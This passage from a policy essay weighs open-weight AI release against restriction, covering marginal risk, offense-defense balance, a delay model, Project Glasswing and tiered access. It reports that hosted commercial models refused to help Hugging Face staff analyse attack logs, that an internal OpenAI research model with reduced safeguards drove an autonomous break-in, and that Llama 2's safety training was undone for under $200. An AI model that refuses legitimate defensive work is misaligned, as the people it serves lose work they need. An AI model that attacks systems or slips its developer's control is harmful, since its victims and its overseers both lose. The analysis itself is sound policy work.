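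A more basic objection is that many of these actors can already do the same harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is *marginal risk*, the harm an open-weight model adds beyond what people could do with closed models or older tools. Some of the 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

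To estimate marginal risk, an analyst first describes who would attack and how, then asks how much of this harm already happens and what protects people from it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what the open model adds and how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out part of this analysis. Those six studies could not establish by themselves that open models had increased the dangers, though this doesn't show that the dangers are small.

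The method gives very different results for different harms. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. But open image generators let someone with no skill make such pictures of a particular person, once somebody else has fine-tuned the model for it. Several incidents had already caused clear harm. Because the software runs on a phone or laptop, Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally impossible to stop the models from spreading, though websites could still remove the pictures and the fine-tuned models.

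A February 2024 analysis found that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding flaws in software. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. That finding is now out of date. By July 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in simulated cyberattacks. The 2024 analysis also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which is not guaranteed.

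The result also depends on what an analyst compares a new model with. If each open release raises the expected damage from some crime by 5%, each looks harmless next to the one before, but fifteen of them more than double the damage. An analyst who assesses one release at a time could approve all fifteen. The method also allows a comparison with a world in which developers had kept all these models behind APIs, which would reveal the total increase. However, it offers no way to weigh the added risk against a model's benefits, and it can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

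The first premise is therefore well supported for fake intimate images, but its supporters still have to show it case by case for other harms.

### Close rivals and safety

Making an AI system safe can take extra time and money or make the system less useful, a burden commonly called the *alignment tax*. A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend four months on extra tests and still be ahead, but the same tests would put a developer with a three-month lead behind. Diffusion helps followers stay close or overtake, so Cottier expected it to increase competition and make developers less willing to accept the alignment tax.

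Access to the artifacts most people want to restrict, such as model weights, does little to help the leading developers keep up with each other. Google and DeepMind, for example, caught up with GPT-3 without its weights. Withholding weights holds back smaller developers and ordinary users, who are not competing for the lead. Keeping new methods secret would do more to widen the gaps between the leaders, but methods also spread when researchers change jobs.

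Diffusion may even remove a reason to race. In a footnote, Cottier points out that an actor that only wants to use AI has less need to build a model if it can already get one. He adds that companies competing for sales, or governments worried about national security, would still want their own models.

Secrecy can also make rivals more anxious. While DeepMind kept Gopher secret, outsiders couldn't tell how close it was to OpenAI. A government that doesn't know how far ahead its rival is may assume the lead is large and speed up its own AI development.

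Even a long lead only gives a developer the chance to be careful. The developer might spend the extra year on safety tests, or on winning customers before anyone else has a comparable product. The second premise is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much safety work a longer lead would produce. The premise also supports limits on chips, and perhaps secrecy about methods, more than limits on weights.

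### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics answered that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software apply to AI.

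Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publication helps them little.

Other weaknesses have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. There was no simple fix short of giving up master keys, and any fix would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. In a later case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software might detect fake voices, but using it would mean monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

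Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. The actors who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone".

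Different artifacts help different groups. A new insight helps strong research groups that nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups that could not have written their own, and model weights help people who could not afford the training run.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and that it does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their argument is strongest for AI that imitates people. It is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because a patch is at least possible. Developers nonetheless restricted access most tightly in that field in 2026.

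Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. This is a sensible way to set a shared rule, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. But it doesn't predict what one developer achieves by acting alone. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, for example, two recent graduates published a copy.

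### Who waits longer?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the comparison between attackers and defenders into a mathematical model. Suppose a developer keeps a powerful model closed. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, look for a substitute. So do defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. Each group has a constant rate, λ, at which its members succeed. The chance of having a substitute after t years, and the average wait, are

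chance = 1 − e^(−λt)

mean wait = 1 ÷ λ

The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for the first two groups, and nobody has measured the true values. The last column assumes that opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, cannot get one any other way.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Mean wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | No substitute |
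| Have a substitute within one year | 61% | 50% | 0% |
| Would gain access at the one-year mark only because of release | 39% | 50% | 100% |

At these rates, keeping the model closed holds back defenders for longer than the adversaries it is meant to stop. After a year, releasing it would help defenders more than adversaries, because a larger share of adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But release would help opportunists most, so whether it does good depends on how many of them there are and how much damage they could do.

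The comparison between adversaries and defenders also assumes that the model is equally useful to both. If it is more than about 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defence, the result reverses, and release adds more to the adversaries than to the defenders after one year, even at these rates.

An adversary may have several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation or another developer's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that distillation supplies 0.30 of the adversaries' 0.95. If providers closed that route completely, the remaining rate would be 0.65, and the mean wait would rise to

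1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54 years

If distillation were blocked, adversaries would wait slightly longer than defenders, as long as the defenders hadn't relied on distillation themselves. Closing a route that mostly attackers use can therefore be better than keeping a model from everyone.

The assumption of constant rates is unrealistic. It gives an adversary about an 8% chance of success each month until it succeeds. That might be roughly right for theft, but an actor that has to train its own model has almost no chance in the first month and a much better one after a year.

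The routes aren't independent either. When a company publishes a comparable open-weight model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. If most of them get their substitute this way, their waits will be much closer in length than in the table. Blocked distillers may also put more effort into theft, so closing one route would probably add less than the half-year in the example. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shared events and treats a substitute as either adequate or not, although a real one may be good at some tasks and poor at others.

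Commey then compares four policies, taking into account other benefits of access, misuse by opportunists, and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing the model immediately with safeguards came out best in 44%, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it in 31%, keeping it closed in 18%, and publishing it immediately with minimal restrictions in 7%.

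These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The exercise is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure, including how long each group takes to find a substitute.

Commey assumes that sophisticated actors will remove a published model's safeguards but that the safeguards will still deter many opportunists, which may be too favorable to open release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Anyone who does this can upload the altered model, and opportunists then only need to download it. The safeguards probably deter fewer opportunists when such copies are easy to find.

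### When safeguards stop the defender

A case from July 2026 gives some support to the worry about defenders. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, which also kept sensitive records from reaching an outside company.

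OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running in tests with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the attack. The public had no access to that model. Restricting a model to its developer therefore doesn't prevent harm if the developer loses control of it.

Lambert and Brand use the case to argue against American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Attackers around the world would keep improving with each new release, while law-abiding American companies would have to defend themselves with worse models. This is a good argument against banning the use of models that anyone can download. It has much less bearing on whether a developer should publish a model that nobody else has yet.

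The case is a single incident with no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that hosted models usually fail defenders. A provider could solve the problem without publishing anything, by letting verified incident responders switch off some safeguards in an emergency. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model as a backup.

### Using the time

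If restriction delays attackers, defenders still have to use the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes generally available an *adaptation buffer*. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by controlling chips and weights and building in safeguards.

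She distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier always requires enormous computing power, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a government can delay the ability's spread but can't prevent it for long.

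During the buffer, a government could help hospitals and power companies replace weak security, or pay for defensive software built with the newest models. It could also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these measures, many of which don't involve AI, as sketches and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

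Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the publication of weights and by testing for dangerous abilities early enough that preparation starts before the abilities fully arrive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, partly because limiting diffusion gets harder as the number of developers grows.

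Toner doesn't claim this will be enough. The buffer could be too short for slow-moving institutions, and someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't cover the risk that people lose control of an AI system, since society has less experience with that than with criminals who get better tools.

Commey gives an exact condition for early access to work: a chosen defender must put its protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, adversaries succeed at rate λ and publication comes after τ years, the chance of this is

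μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative figure for μ is 2.5, which means a defender takes about five months on average. With the earlier rate of 0.95 for adversaries and a six-month window, the chance of success is about 60%. Even if the developer never published, the chance would rise only to 72%, because some adversaries would still be faster than the defender. In another of Commey's examples, the defenders are slow and the adversaries fast (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), and a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

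The formula describes one typical defender. An attacker can look for any organisation that hasn't finished its defences, so protecting 60% of organisations may still leave plenty of targets.

### What happened with Mythos Preview

The best test so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. They now had more trouble checking flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed than finding them.

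Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%, according to Anthropic as quoted by the link blog skybrian. Anthropic gave three reasons: many maintainers were still early in the 90 days it allows before disclosure, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and maintainers were already overloaded.

Anthropic also said that such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with so few patches unless most of the reports were very recent or the average covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed. If it covers only fixed flaws, it leaves out the slow cases and makes repair look faster than it is.

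In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for others to judge its data. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, the restriction gave defenders no real head start, because attackers could already use something as good. But the UK's AI Security Institute measured a large jump in cyber ability with Mythos Preview. Its tests covered attacks as well as finding flaws, so the two judgements may be about somewhat different abilities.

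In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The White House followed in July with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for the number of flaws fixed.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind in cyber ability, as they have recently, attackers could expect a freely available equivalent between August and November 2026, or later if such a large jump proved harder to match. Defenders clearly used the time to look for flaws, but the early figures don't show that they could fix them fast enough. More money for maintainers might have done more good than a few extra months of secrecy.

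### What restriction costs

Advocates of open release want society to count what it loses when a model stays closed. Kapoor and colleagues first consider who decides how a model should behave. A company that keeps its model closed decides this for every user, while people with the weights can change the model's behaviour to suit their own community or work.

Open weights also help people who can't send their data to another company, such as hospitals with patient records. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models. Some research is only possible without a provider's filters. In one study, researchers simulated how people behave online, including their abusive posts, which most hosted models would refuse to write.

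Another argument for letting models spread is that it increases competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Anyone who downloads the models avoids that expense and can build a product on them. According to Commey, Meta claimed that developers could run its larger Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of GPT-4o. Customers who can switch to an open model are also harmed less if a provider raises its prices or closes their accounts.

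A wider choice of models also makes society less fragile. In 2018 researchers revealed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which affected a huge number of computers because their processors had similar designs. If thousands of services depend on one AI model, they may all fail in the same way.

Kapoor and colleagues admit limits to these benefits. Without the training data, outsiders can't fully check a model for bias. Open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Developers of open models also see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

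Companies are poor judges of whether slowing the spread does more good than harm. As Commey points out, a developer that keeps its model closed protects its subscription income whether or not this makes anyone safer. But a developer may also publish a model to undercut its rivals, leaving other people to suffer the harm from misuse.

If a government enforces the restriction, the burden can grow over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares such a policy to the control of nuclear weapons, which has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of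 land, because ordinary soil contains tiny amounts of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability face the same problem, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

Toh and Jain accept most of the benefits of open weights and try to keep them by restricting only the strongest models. They propose three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, research models would come with checks that tighten as the models become more capable, and frontier models would be available only to approved organisations. Their main reason is that a developer tests one version of a model before release, but the public can then create many altered versions that nobody has tested.

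Their proposal leaves regulators with a difficult choice about where to draw the top line. If they fix it at a certain level of ability, more developers will cross it each year as training gets cheaper, and the restricted tier will grow to include models that small companies can build. If they move the line up with the frontier, the restriction will only delay the spread of each ability, more like Toner's buffer than a lasting ban.

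The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation would, when pressed, be content with a delay of a year or two. They are often at least as worried about losing control of AI as about terrorists, but present misuse as their main reason because it sounds more respectable. A temporary delay reduces competition and scrutiny far less than a permanent restriction does, so the fifth premise is much easier to defend for a delay.

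### Spreading some artifacts and withholding others

Cottier preferred *differential diffusion* to stopping diffusion altogether. Differential diffusion means spreading artifacts that reduce risk while withholding those that increase it. For example, a company could publish tools that help others deploy models safely but keep its best training methods secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest ways to do something similar within a single project. Researchers who discover a new kind of attack could put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first, along with advice on how to use them. They could describe the basic result publicly and share the riskier code only with other scientists.

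Controlling the spread of knowledge works best when each piece of knowledge helps only attackers or only defenders. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bomb shelter, and vice versa, so a country could publish the shelter plans and classify the centrifuge plans.

Much AI work is useful to both attackers and defenders. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly so that people could learn to detect such text, and they could use the same model as a detector. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. A propagandist with a copy could do the same and publish only what passed, so giving everyone the detector would also improve the fakes.

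The same problem affects safety research. A government can use a set of realistic hacking problems to measure how dangerous a model is, but a developer can use the same set to train a model to hack better. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly to make them follow people's intentions more reliably. OpenAI later used this technique to make ChatGPT, which helped set off the commercial race that many safety researchers now worry about.

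Even a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the maker changed and attack everyone who hasn't yet updated. Publishing the patch is still the right choice, because most users can install it easily. When the choice is less clear, a developer could give an artifact to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the small organisations and volunteers who most need help are the least likely to be selected.
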